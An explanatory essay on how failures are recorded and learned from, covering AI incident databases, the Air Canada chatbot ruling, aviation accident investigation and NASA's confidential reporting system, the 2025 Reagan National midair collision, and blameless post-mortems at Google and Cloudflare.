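# Recording Failures to Learn from Them: Post-Mortems and Incident Databases in AI and Engineering

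## What a failure record is and what it is for

A failure record is a written account of something that went wrong, which people keep so that others can avoid repeating it. Airlines, hospitals, chemical plants and software companies keep such records, and since 2018 researchers and public bodies have also built archives of failures in artificial intelligence (AI). *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, gives the usual reason, which is that incidents "may recur ad infinitum" without some formal way of learning from them. The records differ a good deal in what they contain and whom they serve, and these differences cause much of the difficulty in using them.

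### The basic terms

Suppose an online clothing shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks the shop's chatbot about refunds, and it tells her she has 60 days. She buys a $200 coat and sends it back on day 45, but the shop refuses to refund her.

This is an incident, an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written by two analysts at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the kinds of harm that count. These are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the $200 qualifies. The definition also includes harm to which a system leads indirectly, so the case is an incident even though a clerk, and not the chatbot, turned the refund down.

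A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), a report on American health care, defines it as an act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not because of chance, prevention or mitigation. In the coat example, the customer might avoid harm by chance because she likes the coat and keeps it. Prevention would be a clerk telling her the right rule when she rings the shop before buying. Mitigation would be an employee reading the chat the next day and writing to her while she still has time to send the coat back.

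A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In this example, the hazard is the old help file that the chatbot takes its answers from, which still gives a 60-day return period. The file becomes a hazard on the day the shop shortens that period, even if no customer asks about refunds for months.

Writers draw these distinctions differently. Perset and Aranda file near misses under hazards, while Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, a study of workplace safety, count them as incidents because, in their view, accidents and near misses have similar causes and only the defences in between determine which one results. If that is right, the shop can learn as much from the customer who kept her coat as from the one who lost $200.

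A post-mortem is a written account, made after a failure, of what happened, why, and what will change. The shop's post-mortem would state how many customers received the wrong answer and when somebody corrected it. It would probably list several contributing factors, the conditions that together produced the failure: an employee updated the public returns page but not the help file, nobody tested the chatbot on refund questions after the change, and the clerk who took the first complaint had nowhere to send it. It would end with action items, which are specific changes that each have a named owner, such as making the chatbot read the same returns page that customers see.

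An incident database is a searchable archive of many incidents recorded in a common format. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors distinguish an incident from a report, which is one account of an incident, such as a news article. Several reports may describe the same incident, so counting reports is a poor way to count failures.

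### From an event to a change

Writing down the coat incident does not by itself correct the chatbot. People have to notice the failure, report it and investigate it, then store the account, label it and count it with others. Later, someone who needs the account has to find it, and something has to change as a result.

Failures can be hard to notice. Nothing crashed when the chatbot gave its answer. Software that watches for error messages and slow replies would have recorded a successful conversation, and the customer was the first to learn otherwise, 45 days later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The analysis could not count failures that nobody recognized, such as when a customer wrongly assumes she misread the rule.

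Reporting depends on whether the clerk knows where to send the complaint and expects no trouble for sending it. Early numbers can be very low. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an American report on medical error, gives the example of Colorado, where a state programme for reporting adverse events in health care received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. The report attributes such slow starts to underreporting, and a rising count of this kind is weak evidence that care became more dangerous.

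The investigator then has to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong period. If the shop concludes only that the chatbot was wrong, it will correct one sentence, and the next policy change will produce the same failure. To find the cause, the investigator needs the conversation, the help file as it stood that day, and an account of who changed the rule and whom they told. Sidhu and colleagues therefore treat preserving technical and organisational context as part of monitoring. This has to happen before anyone knows there will be an investigation, because a shop that has already overwritten its help file may never establish the cause.

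The label on an account affects who can find it later. If the shop files the coat case under "refunds", an engineer elsewhere who is building a chatbot to answer questions about delivery times, and has the same problem with stale documents, won't find the case by searching for that problem. Organisations also often store reports without analysing them. The Institute of Medicine interviewed 13 American states that collected reports from hospitals and nursing homes, and found that few of them combined the reports or looked for trends. The states mentioned a lack of resources, and reports that had too little detail or were too inconsistent to compare.

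Even a good account that reaches the right reader may change nothing. Drupsteen and colleagues divided the path from report to prevention into eleven steps and asked Dutch safety professionals how their organisations handled each one. The 303 complete answers came from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. Almost all respondents (98%) worked somewhere with a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, but only 53% had one for evaluating the remedy afterwards. In daily practice, 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned remedies well, 51% that it carried them out well, and 38% that it evaluated them well.

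The researchers multiplied these four shares and concluded that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn. But the shares count professionals who were satisfied with each stage, so they don't show how many lessons survived it. Multiplying them also assumes that a firm's performance at one stage has no bearing on its performance at the next. That seems wrong, since respondents who rated one stage highly tended to rate the others highly too. The share of organisations that do all four stages well could be anywhere up to 38%. There is better evidence that organisations are weak at the last stage. The researchers also visited three companies and found no case in which anyone had checked whether a measure prevented further incidents. When the companies did evaluate a measure, they mostly confirmed that someone had carried it out. The shop would be doing the same if it confirmed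 that the help file had been corrected but didn't ask the chatbot the refund question again a month later.

### Three purposes that pull apart

People keep failure records to learn how to prevent a repeat, to hold someone responsible, and to inform the public. A record of the coat incident would be different for each purpose.

| Purpose | Reader | Facts the reader needs | Facts the reader can often do without |
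|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to prevent a repeat | Engineers at this shop and at others | Which file the chatbot used, who changed the rule and what they knew, why no test caught the error | The customer's name and the sum she lost |
| Holding someone responsible | A tribunal, a regulator or a manager | What the chatbot told the customer, whether she had reason to rely on it, what she lost, who ran it | How the error arose inside the system |
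| Informing the public | Customers, journalists, legislators | Which shop, how many customers, whether the chatbot still gives the wrong answer | Names of staff and details of the software |

A real case resembles the invented one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's web page on bereavement fares, which excluded claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people,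 and ordered it to pay $812.02, including fees and interest.

The decision is a very thorough record of responsibility. Rivers even worked out the sales tax on the cheaper fares that Moffatt should have paid. But it doesn't explain why the chatbot contradicted the page it linked to. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Rivers didn't need any to decide the claim, because the legal test was whether the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. An engineer at another airline can learn from the decision that such an error costs money, but not how to avoid it.

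The entries on the case in two public archives record what happened and who paid, but they don't give a technical cause either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* gathers six news reports, one of them mainly about insurers that had begun to cover losses from AI, and labels the event as misinformation and as unintentional. The OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024). Its software classed the event as an incident rather than a hazard because the passenger had lost money.

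The AIID's founders wanted developers to use it to avoid repeating one another's mistakes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts that news coverage usually lacks the technical detail for that, but argues that the archive is more useful as evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure.

A longer document could include the facts that each purpose requires, but a fact that helps one reader can hurt the writer when another reads it. Suppose the shop's post-mortem mentions that a clerk reported the 60-day error in March and that the team put off fixing it. No sentence in the document would be more useful to the engineers or to the customer's lawyer. A shop that expects the lawyer to read it has a reason to leave the sentence out. The Institute of Medicine described the same caution among doctors, who hesitate to give information that others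 may later use against them.

Its committee thought accountability and learning were compatible in principle but hard to serve with one system, so it recommended two. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries, and the public would see the results of the analysis. Near misses and minor harm would go to separate voluntary systems, in confidence and without penalties. This division also makes sense for the chatbot. Moffatt's claim required a loss, so the customer who liked her coat and kept it could not bring one, even though her conversation contains the same error. The drawback is that the public may hear about the chatbot only once it has done serious harm.

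For AI, nobody has settled which purposes a report should serve. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a paper on the most capable AI systems, says reports should raise awareness of risks, give developers a reason to manage them better, and let regulators see enough to act. These goals again call for different readers. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting forms proposed by several institutions and found that the forms cover quite different technical information. They attribute this to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for, and they list that question among the field's open problems.

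### Failures and lapsed rules

All of these records begin with an event, but some losses of safety happen without one. Suppose the shop once required an employee to check the chatbot's refund answers after every policy change. In a busy month the check became a weekly sample, then the employee moved to another team and the checking stopped. For a while the answers stayed correct and no customer lost anything, so an incident database would have no entry. A record of lapsed safety rules would include the rule, the reason for it, and the decisions that weakened it, with their dates.

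The reason for a rule often gets lost. *The Prompt Made Sense Last Year* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes an engineer who inherits a support chatbot with a rule against discussing pricing on Tuesdays and has no idea why the rule exists. Such a rule might be left over from a forgotten experiment, or it might be the only thing preventing a repeat of an earlier failure, and an engineer who finds it inconvenient cannot tell which.

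An account of a failure can identify a missing safeguard only after the harm, so a company might also want a record of lapsed rules, which can reveal the loss in time to restore the safeguard. The company would still need the accounts of failures to judge which lapsed rules had been worth keeping.

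## How aviation collects accident and near-miss reports

Aviation has two channels for learning from failures. Government investigators examine accidents and the most dangerous near misses and publish their findings. For less serious events, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential accounts to a reporting programme. NASA runs the best-known such programme in the United States. The Institute of Medicine proposed a similar division for hospitals, but intended the mandatory reports to hold them accountable. Neither aviation channel has that purpose, and courts and regulators deal with fault separately.

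### Accident investigation under Annex 13

The rules for investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted the annex in 1951. Countries may depart from its standards but must notify ICAO when they do.

The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) defines an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures someone, does major structural damage to the aircraft, or leaves it missing. A serious incident is an event with a high probability of an accident, and ICAO notes that the difference between the two "lies only in the result". The country where the event happened must investigate every accident, but it must investigate a serious incident only if the aircraft's maximum mass is above 2,250 kg, which excludes many small private planes.

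Other countries may take part. If a Brazilian-built airliner belonging to a Dutch airline crashed in Kenya, Kenya would lead the investigation, and Brazil and the Netherlands could each appoint a representative. A country that lost many citizens may send an expert, who can visit the scene and receive the facts that the lead country releases, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Brazil's participation matters most for preventing further accidents, because a design fault would affect every other aircraft of that type.

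Each country must have an accident investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control.

The authorities must guard the wreckage and photograph any evidence that might disappear. The investigator in charge gets unrestricted access to the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic control records, and the recorders must be read without delay. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a flow chart from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives the deadlines as 30 days for a preliminary report with the facts and 12 months for a public final report. If the final report is late, the investigators publish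 an interim statement on each anniversary of the event.

ICAO makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires countries to keep it separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. It defines a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the event less likely or less severe, so a pilot's misreading of a chart and the chart's poor design can both qualify. Identifying a contributing factor does not imply that anyone was at fault.

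The separation also encourages witnesses to speak openly. Countries may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or medical details for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. So a witness can't be certain in advance that the protection will hold.

### What happens to a recommendation

An investigation usually produces safety recommendations for preventing another accident. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt them. It sends each one to a named organisation, assesses the replies and publishes a status such as "Open—Acceptable Response" or "Closed—Unacceptable Action". This resembles tracking action items after a post-mortem, except that the investigators judge the response and the public can see their judgement. ICAO made the monitoring of recommendations a binding standard only in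 2018.

The process can be slow. In July and August 2015, aircraft collided in midair in two accidents, one in South Carolina and one in California, while controllers were in contact with at least one of the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that both accidents held lessons about controllers' judgement. In November 2016 it asked the FAA, and three companies that run control towers under contract, to use them as examples in training. All three companies had done so by 2019, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

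The FAA replied in 2018 that its existing training, including a course on "threat and error management" (spotting risks early and correcting mistakes), covered similar events. It did not send the NTSB all of the course material until September 2022, when it also said it did not plan to use the two collisions in its training. The NTSB found that the courses did not discuss those accidents or similar ones, and in May 2023 it closed the recommendation, classifying the FAA's response as unacceptable.

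Less than two years later, an airliner and a helicopter collided near an FAA-run tower. When investigators interviewed the tower's controllers, none of them knew the term "threat and error management" or the ideas behind it, even though the FAA had offered the course as a substitute for the recommendation. This does not prove that the recommended training would have prevented the collision.

### How NASA handles a confidential report

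The second channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), also began with an accident. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots, but according to *CALLBACK*, NASA's ASRS newsletter, no system existed for passing such information to other airlines. ASRS began operating on April 15, 1976.

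Suppose a first officer misreads a chart and descends 300 feet below the altitude a controller assigned. Nobody is hurt, and the crew climbs back. She can report the event directly to NASA on a form, or file it through her airline's reporting programme, which can forward the report to NASA.

Analysts with aviation experience then screen the report for hazards. If they find an urgent one, such as a chart that other crews are likely to misread the same way, NASA alerts the organisations that can correct it. An analyst may also call the first officer to ask what the chart looked like or what else was happening in the cockpit. NASA needs to know who she is for long enough to make that call, so the system is confidential rather than anonymous.

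If the captain or the controller also reported the event, the analysts combine the accounts into one record. They then remove names and other identifying details. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the first officer's name and returns it to her as proof that she filed. Finally, the analysts label the record with terms from a fixed taxonomy to make it searchable, and add it to a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA puts only some of the reports it receives through this full process.

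The database contains the reporters' own narratives, which the programme does not verify, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. So an entry is good evidence of what a pilot believed happened. NASA also uses the reports in newsletters and monthly safety calls with the industry, and sends notices to authorities that can investigate further.

Filing the report protects the first officer in two ways. The FAA may not use the report against her. And if it learns of the mistake in another way, such as from radar, it may still record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she filed within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of it. This waiver of penalties applies the principle of just culture, which forgives honest slips but not recklessness. According to the FAA's advisory circular on the programme, the waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes,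 accidents, or conduct that shows a lack of competence or qualification, nor anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

The FAA pays for the system, but NASA holds the reports. The FAA chose NASA as an agency that neither enforces aviation rules nor investigates accidents. If the FAA held the reports itself and promised not to look at names, pilots would have to trust the agency that can end their careers. Because the reports go to NASA, the FAA never receives the name of a pilot who reports an ordinary mistake.

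NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and more than two million have come in since 1976. It warns users of the database that the number of reports about a problem cannot show how common the problem is. People choose whether to report, and some groups, such as airline pilots with a licence to protect, have stronger reasons to do so than others. A count therefore gives only a minimum. If 50 pilots report misreading a chart, at least 50 probably did, but nobody knows how many others misread it and didn't report it.

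A smaller programme had the same problem in 2025. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects voluntary reports from operators of charter and business flights, and its monthly total fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025), the foundation listed seasonal effects, safer flying and better training among the possible explanations, but cautioned that staff might have been reporting less. AIN thought reduced reporting was more likely, since report volumes elsewhere, including at NASA, remained high.

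### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a helicopter route on FAA charts. The jet's approach to runway 33 crossed that route. Helicopters on that stretch had to stay at or below 200 feet. The NTSB (2025) calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet might pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

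Records from before the collision already showed the danger. In the weeks after it, an FAA programme that pools safety data from airlines and other sources searched its radar data for October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when a commercial plane and a helicopter near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. On 85 of these occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Commercial planes made 944,179 flights to and from the airport in that period, so these closer encounters happened about once every 11,000 flights, or twice a month.

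These counts include encounters in which the helicopter pilot saw the plane and deliberately kept clear of it, as the rules allowed, so the larger number is a poor measure of near misses. It is better evidence of how often safety depended on one pilot seeing another aircraft, sometimes at night against city lights.

The NTSB also searched the other systems for close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. The number 85 appears twice in the table by coincidence.

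| Record | Period | Close encounters found | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data, in the search by the FAA's data-sharing programme | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214, of which 85 were very close | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| A second FAA radar system, for helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 within 500 feet | FAA's air traffic branch |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA's air traffic branch and the data-sharing programme |
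| Confidential reports by pilots through their employers | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Employers and the data-sharing programme |
| Confidential reports by controllers | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA's air traffic branch and the data-sharing programme |
| NASA's ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | Everyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

NASA's public database held less than one report a year, far fewer than the radar counts, but the reports contained explanations that radar could not supply. One pilot on the way to runway 33 described a helicopter whose crew said they could see the plane and then appeared to turn into its path. A tower supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200. Controllers said it was hard to handle planes and helicopters at the same time, as one controller was doing on the night of the collision. In April 2024 a pilot asked for better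 separation from the helicopters flying up and down the river.

Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, said in March 2025 that "the data was there" but that nobody had analysed it effectively, according to WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025). *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony on the final report's analysis, gives a fuller account that shows several separate failures.

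Before the collision, nobody routinely counted the close encounters recorded by radar. The FAA used one of its two radar systems mainly to study how efficiently traffic moved. The agency also had no standard definition of a close encounter. Price (2026) noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, that the first estimates after the accident conflicted with later ones.

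The FAA had software that automatically flagged risky encounters. It produced 874 alerts for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed the alerts, but they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same event. They classed none of the 874 as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during those years. The helicopters were on a route that the FAA had drawn, so most of the encounters probably broke no rule, and a check for violations was unlikely to find the problem.

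Another source was the system airliners carry to warn of nearby traffic and, if a collision seems likely, tell the pilots to climb or descend. During a descent, it stops giving these commands below 900 feet to avoid false alarms near airports. The data-sharing programme studied the commands and noticed some risk over bridges farther from the runway, but it could not use them to detect the encounters that mattered, which were close to the airport. The rate of commands near Reagan National was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, so an analyst comparing airports by this measure would have found nothing alarming.

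The helicopter operators knew even less. When a helicopter without such equipment triggered a command in an airliner, its crew might never hear about it, and the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been involved. The Army did not belong to the data-sharing programme and did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. If it had done so, it might have noticed that, in the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 49% of the flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

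Army pilots had their own reporting systems, and investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in their units. Yet pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The NTSB could not establish why, and it recommended that the Army survey the pilots. The case suggests that freedom from punishment is not enough to make people report. They may think that the form takes too long, that nothing will change, or that a routine encounter is not worth reporting.

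The controllers' 90 mandatory reports about planes and helicopters were among 172,518 that concerned the airport's airspace, and they are easier to pick out after the accident, when one knows what to look for. Similar searches at other airports might turn up patterns that never led to a collision. But a group of controllers at the tower had identified this danger in advance. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 in the same area as the later accident, the group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled hearing little about why their superiors did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots", but the FAA refused because its specifications reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

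The FAA's rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, which would have been another chance to notice the problem. The agency could not produce any record of these reviews for the Washington chart.

Fear also played some part. Controllers at the tower told investigators that they felt comfortable using the confidential system, while other staff in the FAA's air traffic branch said they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. But the controllers had raised this danger openly and repeatedly, so a failure to report cannot explain why the route stayed where it was. The reports had reached people who could act on them, and Homendy describes an organisation that resisted such proposals.

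The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the FAA's placement of the route first, followed by the agency's failures to review routes and data and to act on recommendations. Soon after the collision, on March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended closing that part of Route 4 whenever planes were using the runway, and on March 14 the FAA removed it from the charts. The final report added 50 recommendations in January 2026. In two of them, which address the failures in the data, the NTSB said the FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters, and should promptly tell everyone involved in one.

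### What depends on aviation's circumstances

Other industries could copy aviation's independent investigator, neutral holder of confidential reports and public record of unanswered recommendations, though all three require laws and money. Other features of aviation's system depend on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

Airlines fly a limited number of aircraft types, and regulators approve each design. When investigators find a fault in one aircraft, they know which others have the same part and which country's authorities can order a change. Many AI products also share a few underlying models, so a lesson about a model could spread in a similar way. But in the invented case of the clothing shop, the fault was in an old help file that only that shop used. Other shops could learn that help files go out of date, but no manufacturer could correct the files for all of them.

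The people who report to NASA are mostly licensed professionals who share a vocabulary and know what a normal flight looks like. The waiver is valuable to them because the FAA can suspend their licences. The customer who bought the coat has no licence, and neither do most software engineers, so a regulator that wanted their reports would have to offer something else.

Investigators also depend on standard recorders. Seventeen seconds before the collision in Washington, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. The NTSB knows that the crew never heard the instruction, because the cockpit recording shows that someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the transmission. The recordings also let investigators replay the two flight paths in a simulator and work out that a newer warning system would have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds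 before impact. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a record of the exact model version, its instructions and the documents it used. No common standard requires companies to keep one, and in the Air Canada case the tribunal received no such information.

Finally, aviation can measure many of its near misses in feet. The FAA counts an encounter at less than 500 feet as a near midair collision if a collision was possible. No similar measure exists for how close a chatbot's wrong answer came to causing harm, so people have to judge each case. Relying on such judgements is risky, since the reviewers of the 874 alerts in Washington had the distances and still did not class any encounter as a near collision.

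## How a blameless post-mortem works in software engineering

A blameless post-mortem is written under a promise that nobody will suffer for giving an honest account of the failure. When a website fails, the engineers who run it usually investigate it themselves, without a government investigator, and the person who knows most about the failure is often the one whose action set it off. Software companies have no neutral body like NASA to take that person's account and keep her name from her employer, so many of them make this promise instead.

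### From Etsy to Google

John Allspaw, who led engineers at the online marketplace Etsy, explained blameless post-mortems in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He argued against what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that a company can eliminate errors by removing the people who make them.

Allspaw describes a cycle that starts when a manager shames or disciplines an engineer who contributed to an outage. Her colleagues notice, trust managers less, and leave details out of their own reports. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, and engineers hear less about weaknesses that have not yet caused trouble. Those weaknesses stay in place until one causes the next outage.

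The details that disappear are often ones only the engineer can supply. A log may record that she typed a command at 14:02, but not that she thought she was typing it into a test system. Allspaw wants her to describe what she did, what effects she saw, what she expected and what she assumed. He reasons that she would not have taken the action unless it made sense to her at the time, and that the investigator has to find out why it did. He calls an account that stops at her mistake a "first story". A "second story" treats the mistake as the effect of a deeper problem, such as a test system whose screen looks just like the real system's.

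The essay argues for the practice but gives no figures to test it. Aviation's confidential reports rest on the same premise about fear, although the case of the Army pilots near Washington suggests that fear is not the only reason people stay silent.

Four years later, Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) set out a full procedure. Its chapter on post-mortems cites Allspaw but goes a little further, asking writers to assume that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. Allspaw claims only that the action made sense to the person who took it, which can be true even of a careless action, such as skipping a test to catch a train.

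### The procedure

Google's teams decide in advance which events require a post-mortem. Typical triggers are an outage that users notice, any loss of data, a slow recovery, or an engineer having to undo a release. A failure that the monitoring software missed also counts, so the clothing shop chatbot's error would have qualified because a customer discovered it. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a post-mortem.

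The writer then builds a timeline. Google's incident software copies the chat logs and the list of affected services into the document. Everyone who took part in the response should contribute, because a single team can miss factors outside its own work, and they should do so quickly, before they forget what they saw. In a workbook that followed the handbook, Google contrasts a post-mortem that circulated within a week with a poor one that took four months.

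The post-mortem then states the impact, in numbers where possible. The handbook's sample post-mortem describes an invented 66-minute failure of a Shakespeare search engine, which lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries but no revenue. Google prefers an informed estimate to no number, because a team needs to measure a problem to know whether it has fixed it.

The workbook illustrates the causes and the action items with a real outage. Google was retiring one rack of servers, and its software erased the disks but failed to finish the job. When engineers ran the process again, the list of machines to erase was empty because the first run had already erased them. The software interpreted the empty list as meaning no filter, and within minutes it erased every machine of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, because other data centres took over the traffic, but reinstalling the machines took two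 days.

The workbook's deliberately bad post-mortem of this outage names the people at fault, uses the phrase "careless ignorance", and proposes to "make humans less error-prone", which nobody could check was finished. The good version proposes an alert when more than a set share of machines goes out of service, and a block on any single operation that affects more than one class of server. Each item has an owner, a priority and a tracking number.

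Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the analysis goes deep enough and the fixes have the right priority. The finished document then goes to a wide audience and into Requiem, Google's searchable archive of thousands of post-mortems dating back to 2009. Reading clubs discuss old post-mortems, and new engineers act out past outages with the original incident commander present.

Google credits this culture with fewer outages but gives no figures. Its most specific evidence is a similar failure that hit the same kind of servers three years later and did much less damage. Google attributes the difference to the earlier action items. That is plausible, although the post-mortem did not prevent a similar failure from happening again.

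### One outage in full

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between millions of websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025 the network failed for hours, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The failure began in a product that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model needs a feature file, which lists the traits it should examine. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network so the model can keep up with new attacks.

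At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database to improve security. The change made a second set of tables visible to the query, which looked up columns by table name without specifying a database. The query therefore began to return duplicates, and the file grew.

The bot software had reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The oversized file exceeded that limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software didn't handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. Cloudflare's figures don't fully explain how the file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare writes in one place that the file doubled and in another that the rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 features gives only 120.

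| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the responders saw or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions | Nothing unusual |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (the account gives both times) | Nothing yet |
| 11:31–11:35 | An automated test detects the problem and responders open a call | Errors in Workers KV, a storage service that other products use |
| 11:32–13:05 | Responders try to restore the storage service | Possibly a large attack |
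| 13:05 | They route two services around the newer traffic software | Fewer errors |
| 13:37 | They work on restoring an older feature file | Confidence that the file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop producing new files and test the old one | The old file works |
| 14:30 | They send the old file to the whole network | Most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services restart | Normal operation |

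Several clues misled the responders. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time. To some of the team, this looked like an attack on both, especially after a recent series of very large attacks on the internet.

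The account ends with a public list of four planned fixes, without owners or deadlines. Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' files, add more switches to turn features off everywhere, stop error reports from overloading its machines, and review how each part of its traffic software fails.

Two invented sentences about the change at 11:05 show how blaming and blameless wording differ:

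- *Blaming:* "An engineer carelessly changed the database permissions and took down the network."
- *Blameless:* "The permission change exposed a second set of tables, and the query returned duplicates because it did not filter by database."

The blaming sentence suggests that the fix is a more careful engineer, while the blameless one leads readers to examine the query and then ask why the traffic software couldn't handle a bad file.

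Cloudflare wrote that "there were assumptions made in the past" about what the query would return. This blames nobody, but it leaves out why the assumptions seemed safe and what the engineers checked before changing the permissions. A company that avoids blaming anyone by leaving people out of the account loses the details that Allspaw wanted the promise to bring out.

### Hindsight and the single root cause

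Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. At 11:35, Cloudflare's responders reasonably suspected another attack, because the network kept failing and recovering, the status page was down, and there had been recent attacks. They settled on the cause after about two hours of investigation, which may seem slow to a reader who learns it in the second paragraph of the published account.

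The bias also affects what reviewers ask. In a hypothetical example from Google's workbook, a vice-president says that someone must have known beforehand that a change was a bad idea, and wants to know why nobody listened. The suggested reply is to ask instead which warning signs existed and why people might have dismissed them. A timeline that records what each person knew at each moment helps, but Allspaw expects some bias to remain.

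Several conditions had to hold for the Cloudflare outage to happen, but knowing the outcome makes it easy to pick one as the root cause. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors the internet, summarised the root cause in Cloudflare's account as a failure of the bot management component. That component did fail, but the file would have stayed small if the query had filtered by database, and websites would have stayed up if the software had kept using the last good file. If Cloudflare had sent each new file to a few machines first, most customers would have noticed nothing. Aviation investigators would call each of these omissions a contributing factor.

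For this reason, Courtney Nash, who studies published outage reports, recommends speaking of contributing factors. In InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, she said that nobody asks for the root cause of a successful product launch, although the same system produces successes and failures. She also warned that the search for one cause often ends at "human error", which discourages people from speaking up. On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw criticizes a related method, the Five Whys, in which investigators keep asking why until they reach an underlying cause. A single chain of answers can easily miss other contributing factors.

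Nash adds that fixing a root cause only solves a past problem, because the same combination of factors probably won't occur again. That may be true, but individual factors do recur in different combinations, so each one is still worth fixing. Google's servers, for example, failed in a similar way three years apart.

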